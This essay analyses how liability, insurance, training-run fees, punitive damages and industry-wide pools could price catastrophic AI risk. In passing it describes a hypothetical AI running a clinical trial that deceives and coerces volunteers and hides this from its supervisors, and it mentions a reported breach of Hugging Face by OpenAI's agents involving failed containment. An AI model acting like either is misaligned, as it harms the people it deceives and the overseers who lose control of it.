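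Now suppose that a fifth of each developer's chance of a large loss comes from a weakness that all five share, such as a bug in the same open-source software. Each developer's expected loss is unchanged, but about once in 1,000 years the insurer will owe $10 billion and have only half of that. To be able to pay, it needs the full $10 billion, so each developer's premium rises from $118 million to $212 million.

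Finding more customers doesn't solve this. Xu and colleagues show that if one failure can hit every customer, adding customers eventually stops reducing the insurer's uncertainty. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that all run the same model, the average cost per firm has a standard deviation of about $100,000, and the standard deviation would be the same with 100,000 firms.

This matters even more for insurers of businesses that use AI, since three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the clearest new problem for insuring AI. Many insurers could also pay twice for the same fault, once under the developer's policy and again under its customers' policies. A statute can help by requiring developers to tell their insurers which models, software and cloud services they share with other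 developers, and requiring insurers to add up their exposure to each.

### When to change the price

Insurance policies usually last a year, but a developer can become much riskier in a week. Trout and colleagues suggest testing AI systems every quarter and auditing them fully every year. A customer that fails to fix a problem would face a higher premium or lose its cover. For a frontier developer, the policy should also list events that change the premium between these tests and audits. The deadlines and charges below are examples.

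| Event | Effect on the premium |
|---|---|
| A new frontier training run starts | The insurer adds a provisional charge based on the planned computing power and the previous model's test results. It corrects the charge after testing the new model. |
| The developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters) | Before the release, the developer pays for every year in which it could be liable for the model. |
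| Anyone finds a dangerous new capability | The developer tells the insurer within 5 days, and the insurer sets a new price within 30. Cover continues on the old terms until then. |
| Usage rises or falls | The insurer adjusts the usage charge every quarter. |
| The developer misses a required test | The insurer charges as if the model had failed. |

A developer that releases a model's weights would pay in advance because it could later stop buying insurance but couldn't withdraw the model. If the release adds $2 million a year to the insurer's expected loss and liability lasts ten years, the developer would pay for $20 million of expected loss at once, plus capital and expenses. The other premium changes would apply only to the rest of the policy year. If a new capability raised the yearly premium from $118 million to $160 million after six months, the developer would owe another $21 million.

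The rule about missed tests stops developers from saving money by not finding out what their models can do. Premiums also need to fall when a developer fixes a weakness or withdraws a model. An insurer could effectively drop a developer by quoting an absurdly high premium, so developers need a quick way to appeal to someone who can check the calculation.

### Whether anyone can price one company's risk

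Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, use the example of cyber insurance to argue against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. Trout, who summarises and answers their work, agrees that insurers will find it very hard to compare how risky different AI companies are. The technology is new and changes quickly, and nearly all the people who understand it work for the developers. He adds that a government agency would have the same difficulty.

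Trout's main reply is that insurers can still base premiums on crude measures, such as the size of a company's operations and the industries it serves. Such premiums won't reward a careful developer, but they do make larger operations more expensive. He thinks competition pushes developers to deploy too widely as well as too carelessly, so raising the cost of larger operations would still do some good. Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that lacks basic protections, without calculating how much each protection is worth.

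The effect of a price on activity depends on its size relative to the money at stake. Suppose the invented developer earns $10 billion a year, and doubling its usage would double its revenue and the chance of every loss. If the insurer holds half the limit, the premium would rise from $118 million to $142 million. An extra $24 million won't discourage a company from earning an extra $10 billion. A startup with $100 million in revenue couldn't afford the same policy, however careful it was. Crude prices can keep an insurer solvent, but at these probabilities they would hardly restrain a rich developer.

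### How insurers have priced other new risks

Before September 2001, US insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to Trout's review of how insurers have priced catastrophes. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. COVID-19 similarly surprised insurers that covered businesses for lost income. Many believed they had excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Life insurers, which had long included pandemics in their models, fared fairly well.

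Trout concludes that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they recognise it, even if their numbers are uncertain, but fail badly when they overlook it. By that standard, they are poorly placed to price the silent cover that accounts for most insured AI risk, as they were with terrorism cover before the attacks.

Cyber insurers have stayed profitable while covering a new technology. The NotPetya malware cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, but the industry's loss ratio for cyber policies that year was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and has since returned to its earlier level. This record is less encouraging for AI catastrophes, because cyber insurers stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping catastrophic losses. Staying profitable also shows only that they charged enough in total, not that they could tell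 careful customers from careless ones, which Schwarcz and Wolff doubt.

Trout and colleagues see evidence of skill in the differences between insurers' results. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in average loss ratio between the best five and the worst five widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Some of that gap is probably luck, since ranking insurers by their results would produce a gap even if they were all equally skilled.

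The most impressive evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

This may give the insurers too much credit. Dividing the invented developer's $212 million premium by its $2 billion limit implies a 10.6% yearly chance of a full payout, about 20 times the true figure, because most of the premium pays for capital. Unless the 1981 study removed capital costs, the insurers may have looked accurate partly because their premiums included them. Nuclear insurers have also kept their own exposure small, and the most they will cover has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

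The terrorism and pandemic losses suggest that an AI insurer's worst mistake is more likely to be overlooking a scenario than misjudging the probability of one. Trout proposes that the law require insurers to search systematically for new threats, perhaps together with the government. Insurers could also publish the scenarios behind each premium, without details that would help an attacker, so that outside researchers can identify missing ones.

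## Charging developers for losses no insurer can pay

The invented developer's $2 billion policy would cost the same whether its worst accident did $200 billion or $2 trillion of damage, because the insurer would owe $2 billion either way. Weil therefore expects premiums to track risk only up to the amount an insurer could pay. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than private companies could cover. Investors could supply some extra money through catastrophe bonds, which they forfeit after a defined disaster. But *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) estimates that bonds for five leading developers might start at only $350 million to $500 million in total.

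Even with the $2 billion policy, courts could collect only $22 billion of the $200 billion loss caused by the hypothetical developer. Charging the developer for the unpaid $178 billion, an expected loss of $35.6 million a year, would make it take the whole risk into account. Trout would have the government collect the money before the developer trains a model, while Weil would have courts collect it after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe.

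### A government fee for each training run

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for losses that they and their insurers can't pay. In return, every developer would pay a fee for each training run above a threshold of effective compute. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets as much out of 10²⁶ operations as the old one got out of 3 × 10²⁶, the developer would pay as if it had used 3 × 10²⁶.

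The scheme would work like this:

1. An agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, puts a value on each kind of disaster.
2. Every year, it asks experts, including the developers, how likely each disaster is within a stated time if someone trains a model with a given amount of effective compute.
3. It uses the values and the probabilities to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
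4. Only developers that answered the last survey may train a frontier model. Those that answered several in a row could get a small discount.

Suppose the invented developer trains one frontier model a year and replaces each one after a year. Its fee is 0.02% × $178 billion, or $35.6 million. If customers will use the model for three years at the same yearly risk, the fee should be about $107 million. The survey therefore has to specify a period that matches how long the model will be in use.

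The government couldn't pay claims after human extinction either, so for that risk the fee is purely a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the expected harm that an activity does to other people. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil mentions that US regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of it would justify an $80 billion fee, four times what the hypothetical developer has. Whether to include extinction would therefore matter more than any other choice the agency made, so legislators should decide it in the statute.

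The fee also depends less on how careful a developer is than Trout wants. He criticises the US government's old indemnity fee for nuclear plants, which was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. A fee that depends only on effective compute has the same flaw. Trout clearly wants developers to be able to lower their fees by reducing risk, and he mentions individualised fees. For that to work, the survey would have to cover each developer's own model and safeguards. The agency would also need to revise the fee after training, since a developer could pay the fee for a well-guarded model and then remove the safeguards for a test.

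### Paying experts for honest estimates

Nobody will ever find out whether the true chance was one in 5,000 or one in 50,000, so the agency can't pay experts for being right. Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert picks an answer from a list and also predicts what share of the other experts will pick each answer. The score has two parts:

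Information score = ln(actual share who gave your answer ÷ average predicted share)

Prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average in the information score is a geometric mean. An answer earns more when it is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The agency can choose how much weight to give the prediction score, and the example below weights the two scores equally.

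Suppose 100 experts choose between two estimates of a risk, one in 5,000 and one in 50,000. Forty choose the higher estimate and each predict that 35% of experts will do so. The other 60 choose the lower estimate and each predict that 20% will choose the higher one. The geometric averages of the predicted shares are then 25% for the higher estimate and 74% for the lower one.

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
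|---|---|---|---|
| One in 5,000 | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| One in 50,000 | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.74) = −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.31 |

The minority earns more because its answer was more common than people expected. (The totals use unrounded figures.)

The method encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who thinks the risk is high assumes that others have seen some of the same evidence, so she expects her answer to be more common than the average expert predicts. She therefore maximizes her expected score by giving her real opinion.

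That reasoning holds only if she believes that most other experts will answer honestly and has nothing else to gain from the result. Prelec's proof also assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. As Trout points out, experts must also base their predictions on what they know about AI, not on a recent survey of each other, so he would ban them from running private surveys beforehand. But the government's fee scale would reveal roughly what the experts said last year, so the method may work less well each time the agency uses it.

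**Developers want low estimates.** If the agency averages the 100 answers, a developer that believes the probability is one in 5,000 but reports one in 50,000 cuts its own fee by about $320,000. In the example, the lie loses it 0.67 points, so the developer is better off being honest only if a point is worth more than about $475,000. Trout suggests raising the reward dramatically. At $475,000 a point, the agency would also have to pay every expert a flat $147,000 so that nobody ended up owing money, and a single question would cost nearly $15 million.

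His alternative is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by understating the risk, but it can raise its competitors' fees by overstating it. If the agency averaged the answers, a single answer of 1 in 100 would add about $17 million to each competitor's fee. Using the median would prevent this. Trout's proposal doesn't specify how to combine the answers, though the choice could easily make the fee several times larger or smaller.

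**Developers could collude.** If five developers all understated the risk, they would cut each other's fees by about $1.3 million, even if the agency ignored each developer's own answer when setting its fee. Lying would cost each of them only $320,000 in lost rewards, at $475,000 a point. Trout would fine colluders heavily and reward whistleblowers. He also expects each developer to be tempted to break the agreement and raise its competitors' fees. But five companies that answer the same survey every year could retaliate against one that did.

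**Few people know the most important facts.** Trout wants the vast majority of respondents to be independent experts, so that everyone can expect the others to answer honestly. But he wants the survey partly to reveal what developers know privately. Suppose five insiders know that a safeguard has failed and put the risk at one in 5,000, while 95 outsiders put it at one in 50,000. If people had predicted that 2% would give the higher answer, the insiders would earn a good information score, but the average would rise only to 0.0029%. The fee would be $5.2 million when it should be $35.6 million. The agency could instead adopt whichever answer was most common relative to people's predictions, which here is the insiders' answer, but that rule would also let five colluding developers set the fee.

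**Experts may not know enough to estimate these risks.** The scoring rewards people for reporting what they think, but it can't make them better informed. Even for AI-assisted ransomware, a much more familiar danger, estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. Trout says the available studies of the truth serum fit the theory, but that it needs more testing. Even if it made experts perfectly honest, that wouldn't show they can tell a risk of one in 5,000 from one in 50,000.

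### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use the revenue for AI programmes in the public interest, including research that helps developers reduce their risks. Developers underfund this research because their competitors benefit from it too. Weil agrees that liability can't solve this problem and that the research needs subsidies.

Under quadratic financing, the method Trout recommends, developers and research institutions propose projects, developers contribute to the ones they like, and the government adds money according to a formula. If the contributions are c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives:

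Total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The government pays the difference between this total and the private contributions. If one developer gives $4 million to a project, the total is $4 million and the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the total is $16 million and the government adds $12 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, and Trout argues that the agency would need to do little vetting of its own.

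The formula also rewards a developer that poses as four separate contributors. Trout acknowledges this and asks for basic defences against fraud and collusion. These would be hard to enforce if developers could give money through partner institutions. With so few contributors, the subsidy could also exceed the fee revenue. Five developers that each pay a $35.6 million fee bring in $178 million a year. If each gave $10 million to the same project, the formula would require $200 million of public money, so the statute needs a rule for scaling subsidies down.

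A developer that wants a lower fee will favour research that changes the experts' minds. Often that research will make models safer, but it could also only make them look safer. Money spent on research also isn't available to victims, but the hypothetical developer's fees would take 5,000 years to cover one $178 billion shortfall, so taxpayers would have to pay almost all of it either way.

### Punitive damages for near misses

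Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish the defendant or deter others. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes too large to compensate. He would make developers pay for that risk through punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could have happened.

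In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

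Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | The punitive damages this victim receives |
| N | The expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for |
| CP | This victim's compensatory damages |
| CT | All the compensatory damages the developer could expect to pay |
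| EP | How much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk |
| EA | The average of EP across all the injuries that courts can compensate |

EP is an elasticity. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's $100 million accidents are the only near misses for its $200 billion loss. N is $35.6 million a year, CP is $100 million and CT is $10 million, because such accidents happen in 10% of years. With equal elasticities, the punitive damages are $356 million per accident, or $35.6 million a year on average. If half of these accidents were billing errors unrelated to catastrophic risk, the developer would pay no punitive damages for those and $712 million for each of the others.

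A statute should define CT as the harm a developer could have expected when it decided to train or release the model. Weil instead writes that estimating CT comes down to finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. In the running example, that would make CT $100 million and cut the punitive damages to $35.6 million per accident, a tenth of what deterrence requires. His clinical trial example has the same problem, because if the chance of such a scandal was only 10%, a $2 billion award makes the company's expected payment only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

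N is harder to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and, for each, estimate the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harm gives a minimum, because evaluators will miss some possibilities. Someone also has to decide where uncollectable harm begins. In the AXRP interview, Weil says he would start from a low figure and raise it for a developer that proves it can buy more insurance. He also notes that, in almost every US state, damages for a death don't include the value of the person's life to that person. A court that applied this rule literally would value a quick and painless extinction at zero.

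### Whether courts could make it work

Trout objects that these damages would have no legal precedent and that near misses may be hard to identify. Trout also argues that courts would estimate the risk erratically and that developers would learn too little from the result to change their behaviour. Weil had already answered much of this in the interview.

Weil mostly concedes the legal point. US courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and he doesn't expect them to drop this requirement on their own. He would rather legislatures did it, and he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance could satisfy some of the constitutional concerns about fairness. Two Supreme Court decisions would still be obstacles. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The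 invented developer's award is 3.56 times its compensatory damages, but the one in the clinical trial example is 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would have harmed.

A legislature could avoid the second problem by replacing the damages with a fine that the government collects after a near miss, though courts might strike down a very large fine as excessive. A fine would also work when the victim doesn't sue. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the data compromise reported at the time fairly benign. Weil points out that weakened safeguards and failed containment would also be part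 of the worst scenarios, which suggests a high elasticity. But Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue, so under Weil's rule OpenAI would owe his company no punitive damages.

Weil argues that the scheme doesn't need many near misses. A developer only has to expect that its model would probably have a smaller accident before a catastrophic one. He accepts that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning, and he worries that developers might eliminate the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk. The formula partly guards against this. If the hypothetical developer halves the frequency of its $100 million accidents and does nothing else, the award for each one doubles to $712 million and its expected payments stay the same. But if it eliminates them entirely, it pays nothing. If near misses happened less often than about once in 600 years, the award would exceed the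 $22 billion that courts can collect.

Weil answers the objection that juries are erratic by arguing that individual awards can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He adds that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. But tenfold errors don't cancel out. If half of juries put the probability ten times too high and half ten times too low, the average award is $1.8 billion, about five times the right amount. Juries may also overestimate the risk after seeing an accident, although Weil would tell them to judge it as a reasonable developer would have beforehand.

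A simpler formula would leave juries less to decide. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed one based on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages would rise with the number of items that apply to the accident. Weil thinks the items are often matters of degree and doubts that they deserve equal weight. He would still welcome a statute with a fixed formula if juries could estimate its inputs, but he doesn't think anyone has found such a formula.

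Trout also worries that developers would spend money on lawyers instead of safety. If $3 million a year of legal work halved the invented developer's chance of having to pay $356 million, it would save $17.8 million a year in expected payments. To address this, Weil relies partly on compulsory insurance, because a cautious insurer would examine the developer before any accident. However, some US states, including California and New York, don't allow insurance for punitive damages, so insurers there would have no financial stake in the risk that Weil's formula adds. Developers would also hire lawyers to challenge Trout's fees, but a published scale that applies to everyone gives them less to dispute than a jury's estimate.

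### What a flat charge can and can't do

A government could avoid estimating each developer's risk by charging everyone at the same rate. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for cleaning up spills, has drawn much of its money from a tax on each barrel of oil, set at 9 cents in recent years. The rate is the same whether a careful company or a careless one ships the oil. An AI levy could likewise charge a fixed amount per unit of effective compute.

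In an AXRP interview, Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, argues that a flat tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does the same damage, whoever emits it. Two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, so he wants to tax the riskier one more.

The safety measure that eliminates the invented developer's $200 billion loss costs $30 million. Without any extra charge, it saves the developer only $4 million in expected payments from its own assets and about $0.4 million in premiums.

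| Extra charge | What the measure saves the developer each year | Would it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.4 million | No |
| Flat levy on effective compute | $4.4 million | No |
| Survey-based fee, using the average risk of five similar developers | $11.5 million | No |
| Survey-based fee, using this developer's own risk | $40 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages for near misses | $40 million | Yes, if the developer expects courts to recognise that the measure worked |

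The last two rows assume that the experts or the juries estimate the probability correctly. If they estimate it at 0.002% instead of 0.02%, the fee falls to $3.56 million, the punitive damages fall to $35.6 million per accident, and the measure saves the developer only $8 million. If they estimate it at 0.2%, the fee is $356 million and the damages are $3.56 billion. The developer would then spend up to $360 million to eliminate a risk that costs society $40 million.

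A flat levy with a rebate would be less sensitive to these errors. If the government charged the hypothetical developer $35.6 million and refunded $26 million once an inspector confirmed that the measure was in place, the developer would buy it. The government would have to know that the measure was worth $30 million, but it wouldn't need an exact probability. It would also have to choose which precautions earn a rebate, and the rebate would give developers no reason to look for others.

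A legislature could also combine a fee with punitive damages, since the fee works even if no near misses ever occur and the damages can correct a fee that was too low. It would need to let developers deduct the fees already paid for a risk from any punitive damages for the same risk. Otherwise the hypothetical developer would expect to pay $71.2 million a year for an unpaid loss of $35.6 million.

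## Dividing the largest losses among insurers, developers and government

A fee or a punitive award may make the hypothetical developer take its $200 billion risk seriously, but neither would raise much of the money victims would need if the loss happened. US law already divides very large losses among insurers, industry and government for nuclear accidents, under the Price-Anderson Act, and for terrorist attacks, under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Most proposals for AI borrow from one of these laws.

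### Nuclear accidents: the whole industry pays afterwards

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a reactor's operator owes the public for an accident and ensures that money is available up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives these figures for 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
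| Retrospective assessment | The operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same operators, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | Up to 5% more, or about $750 million in total |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Not fixed |

A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for the private insurance, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. A frontier developer would probably pay 6% to 10% of the limit for catastrophe cover. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the nuclear limit covers the lifetime of each site, so money paid to the victims of one accident isn't available for the next.

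A retrospective assessment is a charge on every member of an industry after one member's accident. Nobody has to set aside the $15 billion beforehand, which would cost $1.2 billion a year at the 8% cost of capital used earlier. But operators might not have the money when the government asks for it, so they must show every year that they hold a guarantee of payment, such as a surety bond or letter of credit (FindLaw, 2025). The commission can also pay on an operator's behalf and demand the money back. An operator that can afford to repay but doesn't do so within 120 days faces a 30-day suspension of its licence and may then lose it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

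Victims could wait a long time for this money. Current rules in the eCFR limit each reactor's assessment to $158,026,000 per accident and $24,714,000 in any one year, so full payment would take seven years. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the industry's maximum payment at about $2.3 billion a year. Once payments exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first.

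No US accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island, which produced the most claims, cost insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Japan's government had to provide money. The liability limit for a similar US accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

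Above the limit, the operators owe nothing more. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the act only commits Congress to consider further relief and doesn't specify where the money would come from. If an AI statute copied this wording, victims of the largest accidents would have no legal claim to compensation above the limit, only a promise that legislators would consider it.

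### Terrorist attacks: the government shares insurers' losses

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 makes insurers offer terrorism cover to businesses and has the government pay part of their claims from attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies. The 2019 renewal set these terms:

- **Trigger:** The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year, across all insurers.
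- **Deductible:** Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before from the types of insurance in the programme.
- **Federal share:** The government pays 80% of the insurer's claims above that deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
- **Cap:** Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes more.
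- **Recoupment:** If insurers' own payments fall short of a yearly benchmark, the Treasury must recover federal money up to the shortfall, plus 40%, through a surcharge on commercial policies. Recovering more is optional.
- **Expiry:** 31 December 2027.

Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in these premiums last year and a certified attack costs it $700 million. The insurer pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the remaining $400 million. The insurer paid nothing in advance for this protection, and any surcharge falls on businesses that had nothing to do with the attack.

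The programme shares only insured losses. If the same insurer had sold the hypothetical developer a $2 billion policy under an AI version of the programme, a $200 billion accident would cost the insurer $560 million and the government $1.44 billion. The programme would not cover the remaining $198 billion. Its indirect effect is larger, because an insurer willing to lose $2 billion could now sell $9.2 billion of cover.

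This design suits a fault in one model that harms thousands of businesses, each with its own insurer, while Price-Anderson suits a catastrophe for which one developer is liable. A legislature might need both, with a rule to stop the government from paying twice for the same damage.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want to copy the terrorism programme's annual exercise, in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation is compulsory for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of those asked reply. Each insurer works out whether its losses would exceed its deductible and how much the government would then owe. One scenario, an attack on nuclear plants,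 produced estimated total losses of more than $240 billion.

An AI version would be cheap, since the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, and it could begin before anyone had agreed on a backstop. It would help insurers avoid overlooking a kind of disaster altogether, the mistake that has hurt them most in the past. It wouldn't help underwriters estimate how likely the disaster is, because the Treasury asks only what an attack would cost.

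The two acts also treat time differently. An insurer that sells a one-year terrorism policy in the middle of 2027 has to consider what happens if the programme lapses halfway through. Under Price-Anderson, a reactor already in the scheme stays in for as long as it operates. Congress has to renew only the authority to add new reactors, and that authority now runs to the end of 2065. AI needs something closer to the nuclear rule, because people may use a model released in 2027 for many years, and victims may not sue until long after that.

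### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Suppose there are five developers like the invented one. Each has a $2 billion policy that pays first, and a nuclear-style law assesses each of them up to $5 billion after any member's accident and caps their liability there. If one causes the $200 billion loss, its insurer pays $2 billion and the five developers pay $25 billion, which leaves $173 billion unpaid. The developer at fault may be insolvent by then, despite the cap, because its customers and lenders have left. In that case the other four pay $20 billion, which leaves $178 billion unpaid.

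Victims would do no better than that without any assessments, provided they could collect the developer's own $20 billion. So a scheme with $25 billion of industry money behind it may add only $5 billion, or nothing, to what victims receive. The law would also need a rule for sharing out the money. With $27 billion for $200 billion of claims, paying the same share of every claim would give victims 13.5 cents on the dollar, while paying claims in order of arrival would favour those whose lawyers filed fastest.

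Having few members makes the pool weak in several ways. To cover the $198 billion above the policy, 95 equal payers would owe about $2.1 billion each. Five would owe $39.6 billion each, nearly twice what the invented developer has. If one of 95 fails to pay, the pool loses about 1% of its money, compared with 20% if one of five fails. (The contrast with nuclear power is smaller than these numbers suggest, since some companies own many reactors.)

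The developers are also likely to lose money at the same time. An AI catastrophe could frighten away every developer's customers, or lead governments to suspend similar models everywhere. If it wiped out 80% of each developer's assets, the four that didn't cause it would have $4 billion each. They could pay at most $16 billion of the $20 billion they owed, and paying that much would bankrupt them. Nuclear operators face some of the same danger. Japan, for example, shut down its other reactors after Fukushima. But a utility still has customers who need electricity, so it is more likely to pay its debts than an AI company whose value depends mostly on investors' hopes.

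A weakness in software that all the developers use could also cause two accidents in the same week. The three innocent developers would then owe up to $5 billion for each accident. The statute has to specify whether a member can owe more than one assessment in a year. Price-Anderson allows this, which is why its limit for a three-reactor accident is much higher than its limit for a single-reactor accident.

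Deciding who belongs to the pool is also easier for reactors, but the Congressional Research Service describes a gap for small ones. Operators pay no retrospective assessments on reactors below 100 megawatts, and a plant with six 77-megawatt reactors could need only one policy of at most $74 million. The government would pay further damages up to a total of $560 million. An AI pool with a compute threshold could have the same gap, and a developer just below the threshold might be the least able to pay for its own accident.

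CSIS also points out that nuclear reactors are at known sites and an accident at one causes a single local disaster, while a fault in an AI model may appear at thousands of companies in different industries, with no common regulator. It concludes that an AI scheme would need a new kind of trigger and a new way to divide the first losses among developers and the businesses that use their models.

### Making rivals pay last

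Equal assessments make a careless developer's rivals pay most of the loss that its policy doesn't cover, which is a worse problem than the small size of the pool. If the hypothetical developer causes a $5 billion loss, its policy pays $2 billion and all five developers split the other $3 billion. The careless developer pays $600 million, and its four rivals pay $2.4 billion.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would instead make the developer at fault pay until it runs out of money, and only then make the other frontier developers pay. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty funds, which make surviving insurers pay claims that a bankrupt insurer can't. The table compares the two orders of payment for five identical developers. It leaves out premiums and, for a fair comparison, limits what each of the other developers owes to $5 billion under both orders.

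| Rule | Unpaid after a $200 billion loss | Yearly expected payments for a developer's own accidents | Yearly expected payments for its rivals' accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $178 billion | $19 million | Nothing |
| Equal assessments, with liability limited to the assessment | $173 billion | $4 million | $16 million |
| Friedman's order of payment | $158 billion | $19 million | $4 million |

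Under equal assessments, a developer's total bill barely changes, but only a fifth of it depends on the developer's own behaviour. Friedman's rule keeps the original incentive and collects more for victims. It is clearly the better design for AI, at least while developers differ so much in how careful they are.

Friedman would have the other developers cover the whole excess in proportion to how risky each one is, with no $5 billion limit. The four rivals would then lose all $80 billion they own, $98 billion would still be unpaid, and one accident would have bankrupted the industry. Some voters might welcome that, but a legislature should decide deliberately, by either setting a ceiling or stating explicitly that there isn't one.

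He suggests measuring riskiness with a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI products. US bank regulators use a similar kind of formula to set each bank's deposit insurance premium. Like a flat levy on computing power, his formula wouldn't reward a developer for being careful unless it also measured safeguards.

Friedman worries that it may sometimes be harmful to make the developer at fault go bankrupt before its rivals have to contribute. The developer might be close to a breakthrough in safety research, or its staff and models might end up with a less scrupulous company, perhaps abroad. He therefore considers other triggers for the rivals' contributions, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer could pay, or a decision by an official. To preserve the developer's incentive to be careful, the rivals' money could be a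 loan that it repays over time, and it could lose access to government grants and legal safe harbours.

The loan looks like the best of these options. A developer that needed $20 billion from its rivals could keep operating and owe them the money for decades. Leaving the decision to an official's discretion looks worst, because every developer facing bankruptcy would claim to be close to a safety breakthrough, and the official would have to decide within days of a catastrophe.

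Friedman hopes that developers will monitor each other once they share the bill. In the running example, each rival expects to pay $1 million a year for the invented developer's accidents, which wouldn't pay for many inspectors. Executives may fear a sudden $5 billion bill more than its average cost suggests, and might therefore spend more on monitoring, but they would still have to persuade a competitor to show them its unreleased models. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow such agreements. It would need to be narrow, since competitors could use the same meetings to discuss prices or how to keep out new companies.

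Friedman's argument for shared research is stronger. Suppose one research project costs $30 million a year and would eliminate the chance of a $200 billion loss at each of the five developers. If developers don't share losses, each saves $4.4 million a year in its own payments and premiums. That totals $22 million, which is less than the project costs. Under Friedman's rule with the $5 billion limit, each also saves the $4 million it would have expected to pay for its rivals' losses. The total rises to $42 million, and all five gain if they pay $6 million each. They still have to agree to do so, because each would prefer that the other four paid.

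### A federal layer, prepared in advance

Even under Friedman's rule, victims of the largest loss would be short by well over $100 billion. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop. Private insurance or the developers themselves would pay about the first $500 million. Retrospective assessments, which are charges collected after a loss, would fund a second layer in the low tens of billions, and the government would pay losses above that.

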